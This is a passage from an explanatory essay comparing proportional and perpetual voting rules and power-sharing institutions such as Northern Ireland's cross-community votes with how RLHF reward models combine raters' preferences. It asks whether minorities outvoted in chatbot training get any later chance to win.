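The 40 then win the fifth, seventh and tenth decisions, so after ten the majority has won six and the minority four. The totals are the same if ties go to the minority. Nobody has to save votes or guess what will come up next, and members of the minority don't have to coordinate.

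The calculation is less reliable when people sometimes agree. A decision that everyone supports counts as a win for everyone, which lowers all the weights and means that each later win lowers them by less. If the group makes five unanimous decisions first, the 40 have to wait until the fifth contested decision, instead of the second, to win one. Whoever sets the agenda could delay the minority's turn by adding questions with obvious answers.

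Long losing runs are also possible, because the rule counts how many times a voter has won, not when. Lackner's Perpetual Reset limits these runs by adding one to a voter's weight after each defeat and returning it to one after a win. With n voters, no one can lose 2n − 2 decisions in a row, but for 100 voters this still allows 197 consecutive defeats. Perpetual Reset isn't proportional either. With fixed sides of 60 and 40, the two groups would alternate, each winning five of ten decisions.

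Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, prove that a rule whose weights depend only on past wins, or only on past defeats, can have at most one of three properties: being proportional when opinions never change, ignoring unanimous decisions, and limiting losing runs. A more complicated rule, which Lackner calls Perpetual Consensus, has all three, but its weights are harder to explain to the people bound by the results.

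Compensating losers also gives people a reason to pretend they have lost. Suppose everyone wants a new bridge. If the 40 vote honestly, they don't win until the third contested decision afterwards. If they pretend to oppose the bridge, it still passes by 60 to 40, but they count as losers and win the next contested decision. Strategic voters under storable votes decide what matters most to them, which is useful information, but under this rule they invent disagreement.

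### Guarantees for groups that nobody has named

In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) study what a voting rule can guarantee groups in general. Their basic requirement is that if some percentage of voters agree in every round, at least that percentage of the decisions should please them. A stronger version also gives a smaller guarantee to groups that agree in only some rounds. For example, if 40% of voters agree in five of ten rounds, they are entitled to two decisions.

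The guarantee covers any group of voters who agree, so nobody has to register as a member of a minority, and someone can belong to one group on schools and another on taxes. But it doesn't ensure that every member likes the promised number of decisions. Some versions only require that each promised decision pleases at least one member, who can be a different person each time. Others require that at least one member likes the full number, but the others may like fewer.

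The three rules they recommend differ in how much information about the future they require. Sequential Phragmén, which adapts an 1894 method for electing the Swedish parliament, requires none. Each decision creates one unit of burden, which the supporters of the winning option share, and the rule picks the option that keeps the highest total burden among its supporters as low as possible. In the example with 60 and 40 people, winning the first decision would give each of the 60 a burden of a sixtieth of a unit, or each of the 40 a fortieth, so the 60 win. A second win would raise the burden of each of the 60 to two sixtieths, which is more than a fortieth, so the 40 win next. The first four winners are the same as in the table.

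The Method of Equal Shares can be used only when the number of decisions is known in advance. Each person gets one unit of imaginary money, and with 100 people and ten decisions, each decision costs ten units. Members of the 60-person majority each pay less per decision because more people share the price, so the majority wins the first six and runs out of money. The minority of 40 then buys the last four. The totals match those under Phragmén's method, but the minority loses six times in a row before its first win. If repeated defeat wears down consent, this is a serious drawback that counting total wins would not reveal.

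The third rule, Proportional Approval Voting, gives the strongest guarantees but needs everyone's preferences on every question before making any decision. It might suit a coalition writing its programme for the next four years, but not a parliament that does not know what it will have to decide.

Researchers tested proportional voting rules on anonymised ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, treating each district's offices and referendum questions as a series of decisions. Compared with the usual winner-takes-all count, every proportional rule spread satisfaction more evenly and did better for the least satisfied quarter of voters. Under Proportional Approval Voting, the average voter was almost as satisfied as under winner-takes-all. However, these voters had filled in their ballots for a different system. To even out satisfaction, the rules must sometimes give an office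 to a candidate who got fewer votes than an opponent, and nobody asked the voters how they would feel about that.

Another test used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The researchers trained a statistical model of opinion for each of 197 countries and used its choices as that country's votes in 100 cases likely to divide the countries. A single model trained on answers from all the countries made the same choice as a plain count of the countries' votes in 84% of cases. The least satisfied quarter of countries fared better under the proportional rules than under the single model or the plain count.

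Chandak and colleagues also point out that no proportional rule can be immune to strategic voting. Researchers can therefore reduce lying to gain influence, as in the bridge example, but cannot eliminate it.

### Vetoes in the Northern Ireland Assembly

Politicians in divided countries have mostly relied on institutions that name the groups. Each member of the Northern Ireland Assembly registers as nationalist, unionist or other, and some decisions need cross-community support. A proposal can get this in two ways. The figures are for the Assembly elected in 2022, which had 35 nationalists, 37 unionists and 18 others, and assume that everyone votes:

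| | All 90 members | Nationalists | Unionists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of members and of both groups | 46 | 18 | 19 |
| 60% of members and 40% of both groups | 54 | 14 | 15 |

If all the nationalists and others support a proposal and all the unionists oppose it, the proposal fails despite winning 53 votes to 37. The rule therefore gives each side a veto. Unlike rules that share decisions, it does not let a minority pass anything, so McGann's objection that higher thresholds protect the status quo applies.

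Thirty members can also sign a "petition of concern" to demand a cross-community vote on a question that would not normally need one. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the motion failed because the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had lodged a petition. The rule was meant to protect two communities from each other, but it blocked a measure that mattered to gay people in both. Since 2022, members of at least two parties have had to sign.

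The votes of members who register as "other" count only towards the overall total, so a vote for a party outside the two blocs has less influence on the most contentious questions. In 2001 David Trimble fell just short of the unionist majority he needed to return as First Minister, and three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither bloc, temporarily registered as unionists to elect him. Official groups can also outlast the divisions they describe, because politicians who depend on the groups have little reason to abolish them.

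### Guaranteed ministries

The Assembly also shares out most ministries by the D'Hondt method, which closely resembles perpetual voting and which many countries use to turn votes into seats. It divides each party's seats by one plus the number of ministries the party already has, and the party with the highest result chooses next. In 2024 this gave three departments to Sinn Féin, two to the DUP, and one each to Alliance and the Ulster Unionists, while the Assembly filled the justice ministry separately. The Social Democratic and Labour Party, with eight of the 90 seats, got none and went into opposition.

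A ministry is worth more to nationalists than an occasional victory in the chamber, because their party continuously controls something and, by the usual definition, its voters have won. But if the groups have to govern together, either can bring the government down. The First Minister and deputy First Minister can only hold office together, which allowed Sinn Féin to bring down the executive in January 2017 and the DUP to do the same in February 2022. Northern Ireland had no working executive for about five of the seven years up to February 2024.

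Belgium's constitution gives French and Dutch speakers equal numbers of cabinet ministers, not counting the prime minister, although Dutch speakers are the majority. After the 2010 election the parties took 541 days to form a government. Much of the argument was about the powers of the regions, but the guaranteed ministries also contributed, because neither community could be left out to speed things up.

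### Letting regions decide for themselves

Federal autonomy allows the same question to have different answers in different places. Suppose that 36 of the 40 people in the minority live in one region with 14 of the majority, and everyone else lives in another. If the regions decide four of the ten questions for themselves, the results are:

| | People | Decisions won out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, outside the minority's region | 46 | 10 |
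| Majority, in the minority's region | 14 | 6 |
| Minority, in its own region | 36 | 4 |
| Minority, outside it | 4 | 0 |

Under self-government, the average rises to 6.9 wins, from 6 under simple majority rule and 5.2 when the whole community takes turns. So self-government can give a minority some decisions and also satisfy more people overall, because the 36 can now win without the other region losing.

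In Quebec, for instance, French speakers are nearly four-fifths of the population, though they are a little over a fifth of Canadians, and the province runs its own schools. A 1977 law requires most children there to attend French-language schools, so English-speaking Quebecers have become a minority with complaints of their own, like the 14 in the example. Autonomy does not help a group as scattered as Black residents of Chilton County, or settle a question that a region cannot decide alone, such as which country it belongs to.

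### Small groups and grave decisions

Under each of these rules, some minorities are too small to qualify. Under Chandak and colleagues' guarantees, a group needs at least ten people in 100 to be sure of one decision in ten. Weighting by past wins is better for small groups over a long period, since five people in 100 would eventually win about one decision in twenty, but a very small group may have to wait years. Protecting such a group probably requires individual rights that no vote can take away.

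Weighting by past wins also counts every decision as one win, however important, so it has the same weakness as simple turn-taking. Storable votes avoid this problem by letting people cast more votes on the decisions that matter more to them, but they encourage strategic voting. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting decisions by importance, which again raises the question of who would set the weights. Lackner cautions that the case for including every minority may not apply to high-stakes politics, especially where some groups hold extreme and harmful opinions.

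### Do the losers accept more?

None of the studies of storable, cumulative or perpetual voting described here asked losers whether they accepted the result. Casella and colleagues measured wins and payoffs in the laboratory, and Chandak and colleagues counted how many decisions each voter would have liked. Lackner hopes that regular wins will encourage minorities to keep taking part, but his simulations cannot test that.

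The nearest evidence is about turnout. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021), in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation*, ran a laboratory election in which voting was costly. As theory predicts, cumulative voting raised the minority's turnout relative to the majority's. This is encouraging, because people who think a vote is pointless are unlikely to vote when voting is costly. But someone can vote because her group might win a seat and still reject the outcome when it loses.

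In a 1997 study of 11 European democracies, Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory found that losers were more satisfied with democracy where institutions shared power more widely. Winners were less satisfied there, which also narrowed the gap between the two groups. The countries differed in many other ways, and being satisfied with democracy is not the same as accepting defeat. Elkins and Sides found mixed results for federalism and proportional representation, which is another reason not to assume that sharing power wins over ethnic minorities.

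The Irish referendum experiment gives some indirect reason for hope. Only the participants who lost all three votes clearly lost trust in the political system, and a rule that guarantees an occasional win would leave nobody in that position. But participants who won a vote believed they had won because a majority voted their way. A win that comes from a formula may reassure people less, particularly if they don't understand the formula.

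The majority also has to accept the new rule. In the 60–40 example, the 60 lose four decisions that they would have won by simple majority, and they may feel cheated. A study of these rules would therefore need to question both sides, because the 60 could withdraw their consent under a rule that the 40 accept.

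## What happens when people's preferences are combined once and built into an AI model?

Storable votes and perpetual voting can share decisions among voters because people vote repeatedly and the rule takes account of the votes they have used or the decisions they have won. Companies that develop AI chatbots, however, usually collect judgements from many people, fit one model to all of them, and use it to shape the answers that millions of users receive. This is static aggregation, which combines people's preferences once into a fixed rule or model and keeps no record of who lost before.

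### From comparisons to answers

A language model first learns to predict text from a large amount of writing. Its developers then train it to give answers that people like, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater, often paid, picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. Further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

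Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

share of raters who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60 raters in 100 prefer A, the fitted gap in reward between A and the alternative is 0.41, and if 90 do, it is 2.20. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this approach treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random error around a shared truth. The reward model usually has no information about who made each choice, so it cannot distinguish the same 40 people dissenting every time from 40 different people each time.

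### The voting rule inside the training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that favours answers many raters would prefer to another answer picked at random. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour gets a point each time someone ranks it above another colour, so red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although three of the five people like blue best.

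So Borda can help a minority when there is a compromise option, like the village hall in the council example. When there are only two answers, no compromise is possible and the majority's answer wins.

The rule also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its raters come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. As with the road that 60 people mildly wanted but that greatly harmed the other 40, a small gain for the majority prevails over a much larger loss for the minority. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that barely cares from one split into two camps that both care intensely. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per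 rater would be enough to tell them apart.

The Borda result holds in the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) still treats it as established, but later research has found that actual training can depart from it in several ways.

Many developers first take a majority vote among the raters of each pair of answers and train only on the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Blue would then beat both other colours by three votes to two, so the same five people would get a different result. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that developers can get other voting rules by changing the formula that training minimises, so the rule is a design choice.

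A real reward model also has to score every answer with the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that such a model can rank an answer below one that every rater liked less. This would not happen under any standard voting rule.

Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, and these near-copies can change which answer wins. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add a clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below B. Under Borda, where each rater gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and the clumsy copy gets 40. B wins although nobody has changed their mind. On another question, a near-copy could just as easily make the 40 lose when they would otherwise have won.

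### Ten questions, sixty against forty

The fixed community of 60 and 40 is the simplest case of the Borda result, because each of its ten questions has only two possible answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that, with two answers, standard methods always choose the majority's, even when the two sides are almost equal, if nothing constrains the model during training.

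Developers usually do hold it back, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the result, in which a number called β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. On a 60–40 question, training multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by 1.5 to the power β. If the original model gave each answer half the time, the results are:

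| Strength of training (β) | How often the chatbot gives the majority's answer | Average number of questions out of ten that go the minority's way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.2 |
| No limit | 100% | 0 |

When β is 1, the chatbot works like Saunders's lottery, in which one ballot drawn at random decides the question. The minority's share shrinks quickly as β rises. Taking a majority vote among raters before training removes most of the rest, because the data then look as if everyone had preferred A. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that commercial pressure also favors uniform answers, because companies want a consistent product that is easy to use.

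If the chatbot gives one answer to each question, the 40 lose all ten. Nothing records this, because the scores for the tenth question don't show who lost the first nine. Perpetual voting would have let the 40 win the second question. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the general danger "minority erasure", but presents it as a prediction from theory, not something researchers have observed in a released chatbot.

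People also disagree far less in ordinary chatbot use than in the 60–40 example. Most people who ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet want the same thing. The split matters for questions about religion, sex, politics and what a chatbot should refuse to do.

### What elections have that training lacks

After an election, the losers usually know roughly when they can try again. With an AI model, the developer decides when to train a new one and whether to collect new judgements for it. Companies release models often, but the 40 can't prepare for a release as they could for an election, and the company has no duty to consult them.

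Losers in an election also have a party that wants to win the next one and can campaign for the 11 extra votes that would make the 40 a majority. Raters generally cannot organise, because they do not know one another or learn how the others chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda a rater can still gain influence by misreporting her preferences, but this only works if she understands the rule.

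Finally, voters can see the result of an election, but chatbot users see only the answer, which may look the same whether 51% or 99% of raters preferred it. In Przeworski's account, a vote shows each side how strong the other is. With a chatbot, a large minority does not learn its size, or even that there was a disagreement.

People could find defeat easier to accept when the result is not visible, since they cannot resent a loss they do not know about. But not knowing about the loss also means that they have not consented to it.

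A reward model also settles questions that majority voting would leave open. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, Buchanan would expect the losers to keep reopening the question. But a single set of scores has to rank the three answers or treat them as equal. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a theoretical result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows, although they seem rare in politics. When there is a cycle, an alternative method called Nash learning from human feedback gives each answer some of the time. But if one answer beats all the others, the method always chooses it, so it would not help the 40.

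### Is a retrained model a new election?

Training a new model on the same judgements with the same method is like recounting the old votes. Using new raters is more like holding a new election, but the 40 are unlikely to win it. If the developer draws 100 raters at random from the public, the minority's side has about a 2% chance of a majority among them. With 1,000 raters, the chance is close to zero. Retraining therefore barely changes p in the loser's calculation, however often the company does it.

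Retraining does help if opinions change. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to keep up with them using few resources. Her system builds a small reward model for each rater and has a jury of these models vote on several possible answers. Periodically, new people answer some of the original questions, and the system adds their reward models to the jury. A version called the sliding-window jury also drops the oldest models.

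Such a jury lags behind the public. Suppose it contains raters from the last four years, during which a minority grew from 40% of the public to 44%, 48% and then 52%. The group is now a majority of the public but only 46% of the jury. If it keeps growing at the same rate, it will reach 50% of the jury a year later. Shortening the window reduces the delay but leaves fewer raters, so chance has more influence on the result.

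Freedman tested the idea with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, who voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Each century supplied a third of the mixed jury. Under each of four voting rules, the jury's most frequent choice on all three questions differed from the answer that a jury of only twenty-first-century people would have picked. Freedman wrote the value profiles herself, so this is not evidence about real opinion, but it shows that an up-to-date and balanced jury can still have regular losers, whose losses the system does not count.

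Retraining therefore counts as alternation only if the new vote could plausibly go the other way. If the minority's views stay fixed, that requires a change in either the method of combining preferences or the majority.

### Proposals that take account of time or of several groups

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) make the proposal closest to perpetual voting. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, they suggest that an AI system could reflect different people's values at different times, which they call temporal pluralism. The system would track how well each person has done so far, combine these records into one score, and choose actions that keep the score high.

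They borrow Lackner's example of five friends, three who prefer French food and two who prefer Indian, and imagine an AI assistant that books their restaurants. One possible score is found by multiplying how many times each friend has eaten their preferred food. After ten dinners, six French and four Indian score 6 × 6 × 6 × 4 × 4 = 3,456, and five of each score 3,125. Ten French dinners score zero because two friends never get their choice.

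It also matters when the assistant calculates the score. If it does so only after the tenth dinner, the group can have six French dinners in a row. If it calculates a score after every dinner and multiplies the scores together, the total is always zero, because after the first dinner someone has not yet had a win. Somebody therefore has to decide how long a minority may reasonably wait.

Klassen and colleagues ran no experiment. A public chatbot would also be harder to run this way than a booking assistant. The assistant can identify the five friends and makes decisions for all of them. A chatbot talks to millions of people separately, so its developer would have to record which groups they belong to and which answers count as defeats. Many users would object to that record, including members of minorities with good reason to fear being on a list.

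Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want developers to choose the voting rule openly. In one version of their proposal, a jury ranks several answers to each question, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the combined ranking trains the reward model. The rule could in principle give more weight to people who lost earlier questions. In another version, a simulated vote picks several answers, and the chatbot presents them together as typical views.

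Other proposals share answers among groups without keeping a history. Kim and colleagues' method uses the comparisons to work out how large each group could be, and guarantees each group's favourite answer some chance of appearing. It ignores second choices, and it cannot match the groups' shares exactly because different populations can produce the same comparisons. This problem disappears when a question has only two answers, since the comparisons then show the 60–40 split directly.

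Siththaranjan and colleagues instead replace each answer's single score with a range, which is wide when raters conflict. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. A reward model trained on the pooled choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13% but made the model slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. The method gives raters something like a veto, since strong objections from some can block an answer that most of them like, but it cannot get a minority the answers it wants.

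Choosing better raters solves a different problem, the under-representation of some groups. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes picking a representative panel by lottery, or giving more weight to groups under-represented among the original raters. That would help the low-income students if they are rarer among the raters than among the chatbot's users. It would restore a group's true share, as fair ward boundaries would have done for Catholics in Derry, but a 40% minority would still lose to a 60% majority.

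### What developers ask the public

Most raters are not a sample of the public. Conitzer and colleagues list online marketplaces for paid work, such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, among the usual places to recruit them. Developers also write rules for their models, and some have asked the public about those rules.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's. The software identified two groups that voted differently, and the organisers favoured statements that both groups supported. Like cross-community voting in Northern Ireland, this prevents one group from imposing its rules on the other but leaves out whatever only one of them wants. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting list. It later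 added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In 2025 it had about 1,000 people in various countries judge chatbot answers, and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It made some of the suggested changes and rejected others. Meta has held several public forums with researchers at Stanford University, each on a different subject.

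Developers do consult the public more than once, but these consultations differ from repeated votes because the questions and participants change and the company decides what to do with the answers. None of these exercises set a date for asking the same questions again, so a participant whose view lost in 2023 had no scheduled chance to win later.

### How a chatbot differs from a government

This probably matters less than losing elections, because a chatbot can give different people different answers, while Parliament passes one tax law for everybody. If a chatbot suggests vegetarian recipes to a vegetarian, the meat-eaters among the raters have not outvoted her. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model steerable if it can take on a particular perspective in this way. It also describes models that present the whole range of reasonable views, and models whose answers vary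 in the same proportions as a population's opinions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers have to specify whose opinions they mean, since a whole population, a country and a smaller group may hold different ones. Adapting answers to each region's opinions would be similar to federal autonomy.

Adapting to the user could spare the 40 most of their defeats in cases where one person's answer affects nobody else. Offering several views also helps, although somebody must decide which views are reasonable and may leave out those of a small group with unusual beliefs. Declining to take sides treats both camps alike on a question such as abortion. But if the dispute is about whether the chatbot should discuss a subject at all, refusing to discuss it gives one side what it wants.

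Standard training may also work against these remedies. The 2024 roadmap cites evidence, from its own experiments and others', that such training can make a model's answers match the spread of people's opinions less closely. Users can adjust a chatbot only within limits set by the developer, and some people lose when those limits are decided.

Users can also leave. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a dinner group that splits between two restaurants, and suggest that people poorly served by a system could pool resources and build their own. Leaving a system is much easier than moving to another country, and it makes defeat far less permanent. Leaving helps less if rival companies hire similar raters and use similar methods, or if a person's employer or school chooses the chatbot. Conitzer and colleagues add that a government may want a single system for all its citizens.

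Finally, losers' consent includes obeying the winners' policies, whereas a user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ignore it. This reply is strong for advice and conversation, but it fails when an organisation uses the model to make decisions about people, because they cannot escape a decision by ignoring it. Freedman mentions systems that moderate online communities and inform decisions about organ exchange, donated food and social services.

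### Do the people whom a model overrules accept it?

No published study seems to have measured acceptance among people whose preferences an AI model repeatedly overrules. The closest is an experiment by Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, which tested an AI tool for group decisions. They asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals about work, including a $30-an-hour minimum wage. Whatever people chose, the researchers told them that the decision had gone the other way.

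About half the participants first explored a display of where others stood on each proposal, with recordings of some of those people describing their experiences. The AI had placed people on the display by predicting their views from interviews. Among participants who had not been interviewed, those who saw the display trusted the decisions more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and better understood how the group had reached them. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by the decisions, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

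The display increased trust by only about 0.18 among participants who had spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer. The researchers suggest that these people had invested more and so took defeat harder. If that is right, a developer that consults the public and then overrules it could lose some goodwill.

The finding supports showing losers how others voted. But the researchers had selected the people on the display so that the predicted majority matched the invented result. Seeing this false majority made people trust the outcome more, so higher trust does not prove that a process is trustworthy.

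The study cannot show whether repeated defeat does extra harm, because everybody lost all three votes. It also did not involve a chatbot's ordinary answers. The comparison between AI models and elections is therefore an analogy. It is strongest where one system makes decisions for everyone and people know which side they were on, and weakest for private conversations that a user can steer or abandon.

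The participants in this study, like those in the Irish referendum experiment, knew that they had lost. Most chatbot users never learn that raters disagreed about an answer, and it is unknown how they would react if they found out that their side had lost for years.
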